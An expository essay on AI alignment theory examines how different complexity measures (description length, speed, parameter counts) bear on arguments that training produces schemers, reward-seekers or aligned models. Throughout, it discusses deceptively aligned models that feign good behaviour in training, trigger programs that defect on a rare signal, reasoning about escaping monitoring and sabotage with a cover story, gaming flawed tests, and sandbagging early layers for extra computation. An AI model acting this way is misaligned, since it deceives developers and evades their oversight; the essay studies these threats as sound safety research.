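# How the choice of complexity measure affects simplicity arguments about which goals training selects

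## The simplicity argument and its assumptions

In AI safety research, a simplicity argument holds that training will probably instill certain goals in an AI system because training tends to produce simple solutions and those goals make for a simple system. Researchers have used such arguments to predict that advanced systems will hide their real goals from their developers, and also to predict that they won't. These researchers mean different things by "simple", and their conclusions depend on which meaning they use.

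### How training settles on one solution

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent is the standard way to set them. A program measures the network's error on some examples (or the reward its behavior earns), works out whether to raise or lower each weight to improve the score, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats.

Modern networks have so many weights that the training examples don't determine their values. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on randomly labelled images, and the networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly. A network flexible enough to do this can fit the true labels in a great many ways that give different answers on new images. Inductive bias is whatever makes training produce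 one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well.

A model with two weights shows how training can favor one solution among many that fit the data equally well. Suppose the model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single example to fit, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, those three predict 1, 2 and 5. Gradient descent starting at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), because each step changes both weights equally. Of all the perfect fits, (1, 1) has the smallest weights, as measured by their norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the general theorem that, in linear regression with at least as many features as examples, gradient descent starting at zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm.

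Researchers mostly have to learn the biases of large networks from experiment. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) describes a network that learns to sort blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When the colors are swapped, the network sorts by color, although a rule based on shape would have scored just as well in training. Some bias is unavoidable, because every learning algorithm carries assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*).

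### Five agents that collect the coin

The same underdetermination applies to goals. For example, developers might train an agent on a video game where it earns reward for collecting a coin, and the coin is at the far right end of every training level. Researchers ran an experiment much like this in a game called CoinRun. At least five kinds of agent would get a perfect score.

The aligned model pursues the goal that its training was meant to instill, so it goes for the coin. The proxy model pursues a proxy goal, moving to the right, which coincides with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. The reward-seeker pursues the reward itself, and collects coins because it has worked out that coins produce reward.

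The schemer has an unrelated long-term goal, such as filling the world with paperclips. It knows it is in training, and it collects coins because training would change its weights, and perhaps its goal, if it scored badly. Many authors call such a model deceptively aligned. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a chance of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer when used to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human and understands its own situation.

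The last program is the trigger program, which acts like the aligned model except when a rare signal appears. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, an AI could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. No tester could produce that signal, because the number is so large that nobody is close to factoring it. A trigger program only has to check for the signal, whereas a schemer needs a long-term goal and an understanding of training, and has to work out whether now is a good time to misbehave.

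Moving the coin to the left exposes only the proxy model. An offer of direct control over the score would probably expose the reward-seeker, which has every reason to accept, while a schemer might decline and wait. These differences matter because motives that produce the same behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes once people rely on the system, as Mallen (2026) stresses in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. A small game-playing agent like this one does not know that it is in training, so the reward-seeker and the schemer stand in for much more capable systems. These two motives are less hypothetical than they were. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment now seen in AI systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like reward-seeking. Real systems may also have several of these motives at once.

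### The argument in steps

With the candidates in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several kinds of model would score equally well in training.
2. Among models that score equally well, training prefers the simpler ones. (The complexity measure enters here.)
3. Models of one particular kind are simpler than the rest.
4. So training is likelier to produce a model of that kind.

"Prefers" here means "is more likely to end at". The second premise is an empirical claim about gradient descent, and it has no definite meaning until "simpler" refers to a specific quantity. The third premise must use the same quantity. Evidence that networks fit smooth curves through data points would support the second premise if "simpler" means "smoother", but it would not support an argument whose third premise is that a schemer's goal takes few words to write down.

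Authors define simplicity differently. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) equates it with short description, while Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters (weights) a network uses. They also disagree about the third premise. Hubinger concludes that the schemer is the simplest kind, based on an analysis that splits a model into knowledge, a planning procedure and a goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes both reward-seekers and schemers as simple in one sense, because each has a single goal that covers every situation.

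Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that an individual model has no simplicity independent of the language used to describe it, because a change of encoding can make a long description short and a short one long. Counting parameters does not solve this problem. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, yet by choosing α we can match any pattern of yes-or-no labels on any number of suitably placed points. Sterkenburg and colleagues are criticizing the claim that neural networks predict well because they find simple solutions, which they think relies on the word "simplicity" where it needs a theorem. Arguments about goals need to link training to simplicity rather than simplicity to accurate prediction, but they can just as easily use the word in place of a missing step.

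The first premise is also a stronger assumption than it looks. If developers move the coin around, the proxy model scores lower and is ruled out. Hubinger assumes training so varied that only models with a full understanding of the task remain. But a flawed reward can rule out the aligned model too. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that if, for instance, some of the tests used to grade a coding agent contain mistakes, an agent that games the tests outscores one that does what its developers wanted. Reward then counts against the aligned model, however simple it is. They add that current models fall well short of the maximum reward, often because they never discover the tricks that would have earned more. Simplicity is therefore one of several influences on which model training selects, and its effect depends on how strongly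 training favors simpler models.

### When "simple" only means "probable"

Filling the blank with what Carlsmith calls "trivial simplicity" makes the second premise true but useless. Trivial simplicity means treating a hypothesis as simple just because it was probable to begin with. His example is a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" might start at 50%, so one bit of evidence (one halving of the possibilities) would establish it. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" starts much lower and needs more bits of evidence. Calling the first hypothesis simpler in this sense adds nothing to calling it more probable.

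This reading reduces the second premise to the tautology that training is more likely to produce what it is more likely to produce. The reading is always available, because for any set of probabilities one can design a code that gives an outcome of probability p a label of about −log₂ p bits. Every bias is therefore a preference for short labels in some code. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely, is substantive only if one can measure simplicity without first knowing the probabilities.

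It is easy to confuse the simplicity of a hypothesis about schemers with the simplicity of the algorithm a schemer runs. If most of the models that would score well are schemers, because many different goals would give a model reason to scheme, then "training produces a schemer" may be a probable hypothesis, and trivially a simple one. But this doesn't imply that any particular schemer runs a simpler algorithm than the aligned model does.

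### Why training would favor simplicity at all

Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why the second premise might hold if the complexity measure is non-trivial. The first is that a simpler goal increases reward, because it takes up fewer weights and leaves more for skills that raise the score. On this account, training selects only for reward, and the candidates do not quite tie because the simpler model scores slightly higher.

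The other is that training favors simple solutions regardless of reward. In the two-weight model, for example, every pair of weights that adds up to 2 has zero error, but gradient descent from zero ends at the smallest pair. Large networks may show the same tendency in epoch-wise double descent, where a network gets every training example right but does badly on new data, then improves on new data with further training. One explanation is that the inductive bias needed more time to take effect.

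The two accounts differ on how large simplicity's advantage can be. If simplicity matters only through reward, its advantage cannot exceed the reward gained from the freed weights, and one can weigh it directly against things that reduce reward, such as time spent on extra reasoning. If training favors simplicity for its own sake, that limit does not apply, and one has to measure how strong the preference is. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's reply that these are two views of one process, because one can ask which model earns the most reward with the biases held fixed, or which does best on the biases with the reward held fixed. Carlsmith is not convinced that this makes the distinction unimportant. He suggests that if a house buyer is hunting hard for the lowest price and also has some other tastes that nobody understands well, price is the better guide to what they will buy. He finds the reward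 account more compelling, which is part of why he counts parameters, a resource that training certainly has to allocate.

### Whether the route matters

The simplicity argument compares finished models and leaves out how training reaches them. It assumes low path dependence, which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hubinger and Hebbar, 2022) defines as how much a model's final behavior depends on the details of its training, such as the order in which it learns things.

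If the two-weight model starts at (1, −1) instead of (0, 0), the error again pushes both weights up equally, and training stops at (2, 0), a perfect fit with larger weights than necessary. Further training doesn't correct this, because no error is left. A coin agent could get stuck in the same way. If it learns early to go right, and going right always works, it may never acquire the goal of getting the coin, even if that goal is simpler by some measure. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar case involving reward, in which a model that gets caught using a crude trick a few times early in training may never try the subtler trick that would have earned reward.

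If path dependence is high, the second premise is no longer well supported. Simplicity may still influence each step of training, but one can no longer predict the result just by picking the simplest model that fits. In that case, Hubinger instead asks how many changes separate the current network from each candidate and how much each change improves the score.

The evidence is mixed. Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after the same further training, and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail depending on the random seed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably send otherwise identical runs to different solutions, an effect that fades quickly as training goes on. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) surveys language-model results,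 including repeated training runs that were broadly stable with a few outliers, and a finding that models retain traces of their seed. Evidence on the other side includes "grokking", in which a network does poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as drawing random weights until they fit the data.

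The simplicity argument allows for variation between training runs, provided that the odds of ending at a model depend on that model's own properties. It fails if having to build the model step by step changes those odds, which is harder to test than whether runs vary. Random draws also vary, with no path involved, so Carlsmith regards much of the evidence from different seeds as compatible with Mingard's picture. He still guesses that the path matters, and he thinks scheming is more likely if it does. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022.

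### The measures on offer

The non-trivial ways of filling the blank fall into a few families.

- Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that does the same thing as the model.
- Speed cost is the amount of computation a program uses for each input.
- Levin complexity combines the two, adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits.
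- Average sensitivity is the number of input bits, averaged over inputs, whose individual flipping would change the output.
- Parameter volume is the share of randomly drawn weight settings that compute a given function.
- Weight norm is the overall size of the weights, the quantity that gradient descent from zero minimizes in the two-weight model.
- Goal complexity is the number of extra bits or parameters needed to specify a goal once the model's knowledge and skills are given.

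## Description length: when a schemer is the shorter program

The best-known argument that training favors schemers measures simplicity by description length. In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith explains a network's description length as the length of the shortest program, in a language such as Python, that does what the network does. Two networks with the same number of weights can differ enormously on this measure. One that has learned to add numbers has a very short program, while one that has memorized a million random answers needs a program containing all of them.

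No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, because some shorter candidates may run forever and there is no general way to tell which. People who apply description length to goals therefore reason about the parts a program would need instead of measuring its length. They also need a rule for turning lengths into probabilities. Carlsmith reads Hubinger as assuming that training picks a model with a probability that reflects its simplicity. In the usual version of that rule, each extra bit halves the probability, so a program ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as likely.

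### The invariance theorem

Description length depends on the language of the description. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the example of *Hamlet*, which someone could specify by writing out the full text or by sending a compressed file. The file is shorter but useless to a reader who can't unpack it. Similarly, a program is short when its language already provides most of what the program needs.

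The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. Take two general-purpose languages, each able to express any program, and write K₁(x) and K₂(x) for the length of the shortest program for x in each. One way to produce x in language 1 is to write an interpreter for language 2 and feed it the shortest language-2 program for x. The shortest program in language 1 can't be longer than that, so

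K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c₁₂

where c₁₂ is the length of the interpreter. The same reasoning in the other direction gives a second constant, c₂₁. The interpreters are the same whatever x is, so changing the language changes any description length by at most a constant. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves the theorem this way and remarks that a fixed constant hardly matters for long strings. He adds that it does matter in fields where people deal with short ones, and artificial intelligence is one of his two examples.

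Simplicity arguments about goals compare two description lengths, and changing the language can shift the difference between them by as much as c₁₂ + c₂₁, the combined length of the two interpreters. The theorem therefore guarantees that the ranking stays the same only if the difference is larger than this sum.

### Hubinger's comparison

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would all score perfectly in the highly varied training he assumes, but would behave well for different reasons.

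- An internally aligned model has the intended goal written into its weights.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer in its weights, an instruction to find out what the developers want and do that.
- A deceptively aligned model is the schemer.

Hubinger borrows an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has God's own values, Martin Luther because he is determined to work out what it requires of him, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. Jesus and Luther both represent versions of the aligned model.

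Hubinger then splits each model's program into a world model (what it knows), an optimization procedure (how it finds actions that achieve a goal) and a goal. The program's length is roughly the sum of the three. Every candidate has to understand the world and be good at getting things done, so he assumes that neither the world model nor the optimization procedure differs in length between candidates, which leaves only the goal to compare. He represents each class by its shortest possible goal, because he thinks that goal's length gives a good approximation of the whole class's probability. He offers this split as a simplification that is easy to analyze, and he expects real networks to be messier.

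The internally aligned model's program has to specify the intended goal in full, and that specification is long if developers want something complicated.

The corrigibly aligned model's program can be shorter, because it only has to point to where the intended goal is in the model's knowledge. But the pointer has to be right in every training situation. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This rule is short and usually picks out the mother, but it fails if humans raised the duckling, and a rule that covers such cases is longer. An AI model could likewise point to whatever a certain person says, or whatever the head of the company says. Each of these will differ from the intended goal in some situations, and the more complicated the goal is, the more bits it takes to rule out pointers that are almost right.

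The schemer's program needs only some long-term goal, such as making paperclips or stamps. The schemer works out while it is running that it should pursue the intended goal for now, so the goal part of its program doesn't have to mention the intended goal and stays the same length however complicated that goal becomes. If the other two lengths keep growing, the schemer's program eventually becomes the shortest.

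The schemer's advantage depends heavily on the lengths assumed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simplest long-term goal takes 40 bits, the shortest adequate pointer takes 100 and the full intended goal takes 5,000. The schemer's program is then 60 bits shorter than the best aligned model's, so under the halving rule the schemer is about a billion billion times as likely. If the full intended goal takes only 45 bits, the gap is 5 bits and the schemer is 32 times as likely.

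Hubinger doesn't claim to know the actual numbers. He describes developers as some number of bits "underwater". A ten-bit gap might need only a simple remedy, such as combining several models, while a 10,000-bit gap might mean redesigning how training works. In the comments under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he adds that for almost any way of training, he would be surprised if the gap were as small as one or two bits in either direction.

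### When the intended goal is itself simple

The argument works only if the intended goal is much more complex than the simplest long-term goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argues that the first stage of training a language model, in which the model only learns to predict the next piece of a text, doesn't meet this condition. Nearly all of the difficulty of prediction lies in knowing about the world, and every candidate needs that knowledge whatever its goal. The rest is roughly "make the prediction error small", which takes so few bits that its complexity is "competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals". Satisfying human preferences is a more complex goal, because even a program with perfect knowledge of the physical facts would still have to specify how to compute people's preferences from them.

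The prediction goal has to specify which stream of data to predict, and this adds to the length of the predictor's program. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this stream the predictor's "camera". One camera might be "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". Other cameras fit the training data equally well but differ in strange cases, such as when there are no humans around to collect data. An aligned predictor's program has to contain enough information to choose among them. A schemer's program could leave that information out, because the schemer could work out while running which choice serves it best. But the schemer also needs a camera, such as one that counts paperclips, to track how well its own goal is being met. The comparison then depends on which camera is easier to describe. Developers could make the predictor's camera easier to describe by collecting their training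 data in the most straightforward way possible.

This exception covers only part of current training, because developers use reinforcement learning after training a model on prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that describing the right sort of helpful agent could then take more bits than describing a process that pursues some goal of its own.

Carlsmith is puzzled that prediction error would be a simpler goal than reward. If "get a high reward in this episode" is about as short as "make few prediction errors", then the reward-seeker, which is missing from Hubinger's three classes, is also a close rival to the schemer. Hubinger argued in his talk that reward is hard to define in terms of the model's surroundings, because it could mean the result of a formula or the value stored in certain transistors. He expects goals about people or objects to be shorter. But this problem seems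 to apply equally to prediction error, which is also the result of a formula on a computer.

### Whether scheming needs extra code

Robert Kirk, in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, disputes the assumption that the schemer and the aligned model have equally long world models. To do well in training, a schemer has to know the intended goal in full detail and be able to refer to that knowledge when it plans. If the aligned model has the same knowledge, its goal can use the same reference and should be about as short as the schemer's. If the aligned model keeps this information in its goal instead, the schemer has the longer world model. In both cases the schemer loses most of its advantage in length.

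Hubinger could answer that the schemer doesn't need a stored reference because, each time it runs, it can work out what training rewards, while the corrigibly aligned model must store its pointer in the weights. Hubinger's argument therefore relies on the pointer taking many more bits than a simple long-term goal. Carlsmith suspects that the difference is very small once a model has a good world model.

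A schemer also has to reason about things that an aligned model can ignore, such as why reward is worth getting and when to stop cooperating. Carlsmith thinks this could require additional parameters. When someone raised the same point at the talk, Hubinger replied that the schemer needs more computation but no more code, because it reaches these conclusions while running and doesn't store them in its weights. (The extra computation is a speed cost.)

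That reply works if the planning ability that every candidate shares is already good enough for scheming. Kirk doubts this, since a model can only have a long-term goal if its knowledge and planning extend to the long term, and an aligned model that does short tasks may not need either. But a language model has to predict the writing of people who make long-term plans, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that it will have the machinery for long-term planning, even if it doesn't use it for goals of its own.

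For very capable models, then, the extra code for deciding when to misbehave is probably short, but even short code could erase the schemer's lead. In the invented example, that lead was 60 bits, which is about eight characters of ordinary text.

### "Maximize hydrogen"

The argument also implies that if training strongly favors short goals, and the order in which a model learns things makes no difference, training should produce a schemer with the shortest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith uses "maximize hydrogen" as a stand-in for that goal. A model that spent all its training collecting gold coins would end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen had never mattered in training.

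Carlsmith is skeptical, and common stories about schemers don't rely on this argument either. They tend to feature a coin-collecting model that ends up wanting gold for all time. Hubinger himself tells such a story for the case where the path of training matters. The model picks up rough goals early on, such as a liking for gold coins, and training extends them into long-term goals because a model with long-term goals has a reason to score well. The schemer's goal in that story comes from whatever it learned first, so the existence of a shorter goal would make no difference.

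A defender of the simplicity argument could suppose that things that mattered in training are shorter for the model to describe. Humans may work like this, as "threat" seems a simpler concept to us than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered much more in our evolution. But the intended goal and the reward matter a great deal in training, so the same effect would shorten the goals of the aligned model and the reward-seeker as well. The schemer could still come out ahead, as Carlsmith grants, but by less.

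A strong preference for short goals also weakens the schemer's motive for playing along, which is to have its goal survive training. If training keeps replacing goals with shorter ones even when the model scores perfectly, playing along doesn't protect any goal except the shortest. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's reply that the model would reason about what sort of model to be. It would conclude that, because it might be the model the inductive biases favor, it should make sure it also scores well. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would believe this if it can tell that its goal isn't the shortest.

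The hydrogen prediction is odd, but it could still be true. Anyone who rejects it has to reject one of its assumptions, and the argument that schemers are likely relies on the same assumptions.

### Occam's razor and goals

Hubinger expects training to prefer short programs, partly because he thinks real-world data follows simple rules, so learning methods with this preference will do better on new data. Developers want models that do well on new data, so he predicts that they will move towards methods that prefer short programs more strongly.

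In a footnote, Carlsmith says this explanation doesn't apply as readily to goals. A model with a needlessly complicated theory of the weather will make bad forecasts, but a model with a complicated goal isn't wrong about anything, because (leaving aside some forms of moral realism) there is no true goal to discover. Carlsmith likens training that favors short goals to a person who doesn't believe in moral facts but likes simple moralities anyway, because simple theories tend to be right in subjects that do have facts.

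Training could still have such a preference. Gradient descent applies the same procedure to all of a network's weights, whether they encode knowledge or goals, so a general pressure towards short programs might shorten both. But the success of neural networks on new data is evidence about how they acquire knowledge. We would need separate evidence that the same pressure acts on goals, and strongly enough to favor one candidate over another that scores the same.

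### Two languages that disagree

These comparisons all assumed a fixed programming language. A construction modeled on one of Müller's shows that changing the language can reverse the ranking of two goals. Let language 1 be any ordinary language in which, as before, the intended goal takes 100 bits (using the pointer) and the paperclip goal takes 40. In language 2, the one-bit program 0 stands for the intended goal, and any program that begins with 1 does whatever the remaining bits would do in language 1.

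| | Intended goal | Paperclip goal | Which is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 100 bits | 40 bits | Paperclips, by 60 bits |
| Language 2 | 1 bit | 41 bits | Intended goal, by 40 bits |

Language 2 is just as general as language 1, because every language 1 program also works in language 2 with a 1 added to the front. Under the halving rule, the schemer is a billion billion times as likely as the aligned model in language 1, but switching to language 2 makes the aligned model about a trillion times as likely as the schemer.

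The invariance theorem holds here. The interpreter for language 1 in language 2 takes one bit, and the interpreter for language 2 in language 1 takes a little over 100 bits because it has to contain the intended goal. Their combined length exceeds the 60-bit gap, so the theorem does not guarantee that the ranking is the same in both languages. Müller's own example is more extreme. He takes a string of a million random bits, which an ordinary machine fed random input would produce with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, and builds an equally general machine that produces it more than half the time.

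Language 2 looks rigged, and Müller tried to find a precise sense in which it is. He proposed that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate, just as language 1 needs over 100 bits to imitate language 2, while language 2 needs only one bit to imitate language 1. He imagined a random walk through machines, each imitating the next. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. He proved that it never settles. There are chains of machines, each imitating a slightly altered copy of itself, and a walk that starts on such a chain has at least a 28% chance of staying on it forever.

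Some restricted sets of machines give a stable pattern, but someone has to choose the set, and relabeling the outputs of its machines gives another set that is just as good. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail, because there is always more than one way to encode things as strings. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider accepting only languages that have a short interpreter in some reference language, but they note that this just moves the problem to the choice of reference language.

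In some settings the choice of language stops mattering as data comes in. Sterkenburg gives the general result for a predictor that averages the forecasts of many other predictors, weighted by their track record. Its total loss never exceeds that of any one of them by more than −log₂ w bits, where w is that predictor's starting weight. If a bad choice of language gives the best predictor a starting weight of only one in a thousand, the average's total loss is at most about 10 bits higher than the best predictor's, however long the sequence.

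Leike and Hutter show that agents have no such guarantee. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. For any computable way of behaving, even a foolish one, they construct a language that makes AIXI keep behaving that way as long as the reward it expects from doing so stays above a small threshold. That language gives a short description to a world where any departure from the behavior means zero reward forever. AIXI never departs, so it never learns that it isn't in that world. If the threshold is a thousandth of the maximum reward, an interpreter for the ordinary language, written in the constructed one, needs only about 10 bits.

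AIXI is very different from a neural network in training, but the choice of description language can have a lasting effect in both cases. That effect disappears when data can tell the candidates apart. An aligned model and a schemer behave identically in training, so more training data never favors one over the other, and the initial preference set by the language decides between them. That preference can be nearly anything. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a result that probabilities based on description length can be arbitrary on sequences of any fixed length.

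A real network narrows the choice of language, because its architecture and existing knowledge make some functions easier to represent than others. Together they act as the language that matters for gradient descent, which needn't resemble Python. Some people believe that simplicity is objective and that the different measures all track it imperfectly. Carlsmith has the impression that the measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume that simplicity is objective, and he is unsure whether the constant can be ignored when comparing schemers with other models. Language 2 may be less artificial than it looks. If developers spend months training a model towards one goal, the model could well develop a short internal name for that goal, and its language would then resemble language 2 more than language 1.

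## Speed: the cost of reasoning about training

Hubinger argued that a schemer's program is short because scheming requires extra computation but no extra code. Description length doesn't include that computation. A measure that includes it favors the aligned model over the schemer, and some researchers have hoped that developers could prevent scheming by making training favor fast programs.

### Ways to count computation

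If a program runs step by step, we can measure its speed by counting the steps, either on average over typical inputs or in the worst case. We can also rewrite the program as a circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations without loops. Circuit size is the total number of operations, and circuit depth is the number on the longest path from input to output. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, so the size is seven, but the depth is three because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

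These measures of speed can give different results. In a comment on Carauleanu's *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (2021), Christiano points out that a program can run fast by memorizing a big table of answers and looking up only the part it needs. A circuit can't skip the rest of the table, so all of it counts towards the circuit's size.

A strong enough preference for speed alone would favor tables of memorized answers, which have no goals. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger gives the example of learning to predict balls bouncing in a box. If the balls only ever hit their close neighbors during training, the fastest program checks only for collisions between neighbors, and it fails once the balls mix. So people who use speed to argue about goals usually combine it with some preference for short programs.

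### What a schemer has to think about

Carlsmith thinks a sophisticated model could plausibly reason, without much effort, from a long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. He expects checking whether it is time to defect to be harder, at least if developers monitor the model closely and set traps. He compares this to deciding whether to attempt a coup in a police state where the police keep trying to trick people into attempting one and control much of what people know.

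A schemer could save effort by waiting for an unmistakable signal, such as the factors of RSA-2048. But the signal might not come until the model has done a lot of work that helps its developers keep AI under control. If the schemer instead thinks a lot about how to find chances to escape, it has less thought left for its tasks, and training may penalize it for that. Sabotaging its work in the meantime would take still more thought, because it would have to plan the sabotage and keep its cover story consistent.

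Aligned models and proxy models need none of this reasoning. A reward-seeker needs little of it, since it has to work out what earns reward but not why reward is worth having. A preference for faster models therefore counts against schemers without favoring aligned models over proxy models or reward-seekers.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tries to estimate how much computation this reasoning takes. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps (steps that must happen one after another) on each input. If the schemer needs ten steps to decide to behave well before starting its task, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation. He estimates that a simpler goal would save at most about 0.0001% of the network's parameters. He thinks it would be strange for that saving to outweigh the extra computation, which is a thousand times larger as a percentage.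 This comparison assumes that a given percentage of computation matters roughly as much as the same percentage of parameters, and he invites people who know more about network design to improve on it.

The figure of 10,000 steps is realistic. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits on the circuit depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, and the limit for the largest was 11,662 steps. However, each of these steps can be as small as a single addition. A rough formula from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, implies that one layer of a typical large network takes 80 or 90 such steps, so ten steps wouldn't complete one layer. If the decision to behave well took one layer of a 120-layer network, it would use 0.8% of the depth, and ten layers would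 use 8%.

Other considerations reduce the speed penalty. The model might reason about training in parallel with its task, which would add few or no serial steps. It might also store its conclusion in memory instead of reasoning afresh on every input, but a stored conclusion takes up space, much as a more complicated goal would. Carlsmith adds that training might keep the stored conclusion "do well in training" and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would stop being a schemer.

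His best guess is that the speed disadvantage of scheming outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but he thinks both could easily be too small to affect which goals training selects. Training has to optimize a model very hard before a difference of 0.1% matters. Developers' other choices, such as when to stop training or how much space to give the model for written reasoning, could easily have larger effects.

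### Three programs compared

An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), makes the comparison by writing out three programs. All three call the same procedure, which searches for the action that best achieves whatever goal it receives.

- The "fast honest" program stores a way of identifying the goal that training rewards, and pursues that goal.
- The "simple deceptive" program is a schemer. It stores only the simplest possible goal, and on every run it works out that it should pass training and what training rewards.
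- The "fast deceptive" program is a trigger program. It checks for its signal, then pursues the simplest possible goal if the signal is there and the rewarded goal if it isn't.

| Program | What it stores besides the search procedure | What it computes besides its task |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | A way of identifying the rewarded goal | Nothing |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest goal | Why to pass training, and what training rewards |
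| Fast deceptive | A way of identifying the rewarded goal, the simplest goal and the check | The check |

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one because it contains everything in the honest program and more. The difference is small, since the check can be short and quick. The author concludes that a preference for short, fast programs wouldn't produce a trigger program, although the path training takes still might.

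The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one if the simplest goal takes fewer bits to specify than a way of identifying the rewarded goal. But the deceptive program is slower, because it has to repeat its reasoning about training on every run. Whether training favors it depends on how much weight running time gets relative to program length.

One commenter argued that a competent model would need almost no extra time, because figuring out what training rewards is mostly part of doing the task. The author replied that the honest program could then save space in the same way, by storing the instruction "figure out what the environment wants and do it" and working out the details as it runs. The schemer has to do the same work and also derive the instruction from its own goal. The commenter answered that "I want X" is still the shorter goal, at least in English. This is the same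 disagreement about pointers as in the description length argument, and accounting for speed doesn't resolve it. If the pointer is short, the honest program is faster and about as short as the schemer, but if the pointer is long, the schemer is shorter and the honest program is favored only if the schemer's slowness outweighs that advantage.

The honest program isn't necessarily aligned, since the author allows it to pursue a proxy goal. The post therefore argues against schemers but not proxy models, which are as fast as aligned ones. Another commenter doubted that gradient descent would produce a general search procedure with a separate goal. The author agreed that real models won't look like these programs and uses them only to identify trends.

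### Average and worst-case penalties

How much a speed penalty discourages scheming depends on whether it applies to the average or the worst case, as Paul Colognese explains in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022). Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned program needs 200 steps to answer half of the training inputs and 1,000 to answer the other half. A schemer uses the same number, plus 100 more on each easy input to think about its long-term plans. Both programs use 1,000 steps in the worst case, so a worst-case penalty treats them the same. The aligned program averages 600 steps and the schemer averages 650, so an average-case penalty favors the aligned program.

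The anonymous post recommends giving a model very little time to think and increasing the limit until it performs well. This amounts to a worst-case penalty, which leaves no time for idle reasoning on the hardest inputs but plenty on the others. Colognese suggests penalizing the average number of times a model runs its network before answering. He also suggests letting a network answer from its earlier layers and rewarding it for doing so. He warns that an already deceptive model could deliberately do badly in the early layers to get more time to think.

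Both authors also say that memory weakens speed penalties. A model that can store notes from one training episode to the next has to work out its plan only once, so that computation is spread over every later episode. Tests for deception strengthen speed penalties, because a schemer has to spend computation getting past the tests.

### When the fastest solver is itself a search

If the fastest way to do a task never involved deception, developers could in principle rule out schemers by penalizing computation heavily enough. Christiano asked in *Open question* (2018) whether the fastest way ever involves deception, defining "fastest" as the smallest circuit that solves a problem. Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that it sometimes does, if two assumptions hold.

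Hubinger first assumes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well enough on average searches for a good program and then runs it. Each task might consist of some labelled images and a new image to label, so the circuit has to learn a new classification every time. He also assumes that this search finds a deceptive program on at least one of the tasks. He considers this plausible because the quickest way to search is probably to look for simple programs, and he thinks the simplest programs that can do a complex task are likely to be deceptive.

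He then merges the tasks into a single task that begins by selecting one of the originals at random. The circuit then faces only that task, with its usual rewards. A circuit's expected score on the merged task therefore equals its average score on the original ones, so the smallest circuit that scores well enough is also the same. That circuit runs a deceptive program on at least one of the original tasks. Hubinger counts a solution as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in any situation, so the smallest circuit for the merged task is deceptive.

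The merging step is sound, but it doesn't prove much without the assumptions. A commenter noted that it doesn't depend on the definition of deception and would work for any other property. It also doesn't depend on the circuit performing a search. The step shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The informal argument about search is the only support for the claim that such a set of tasks exists.

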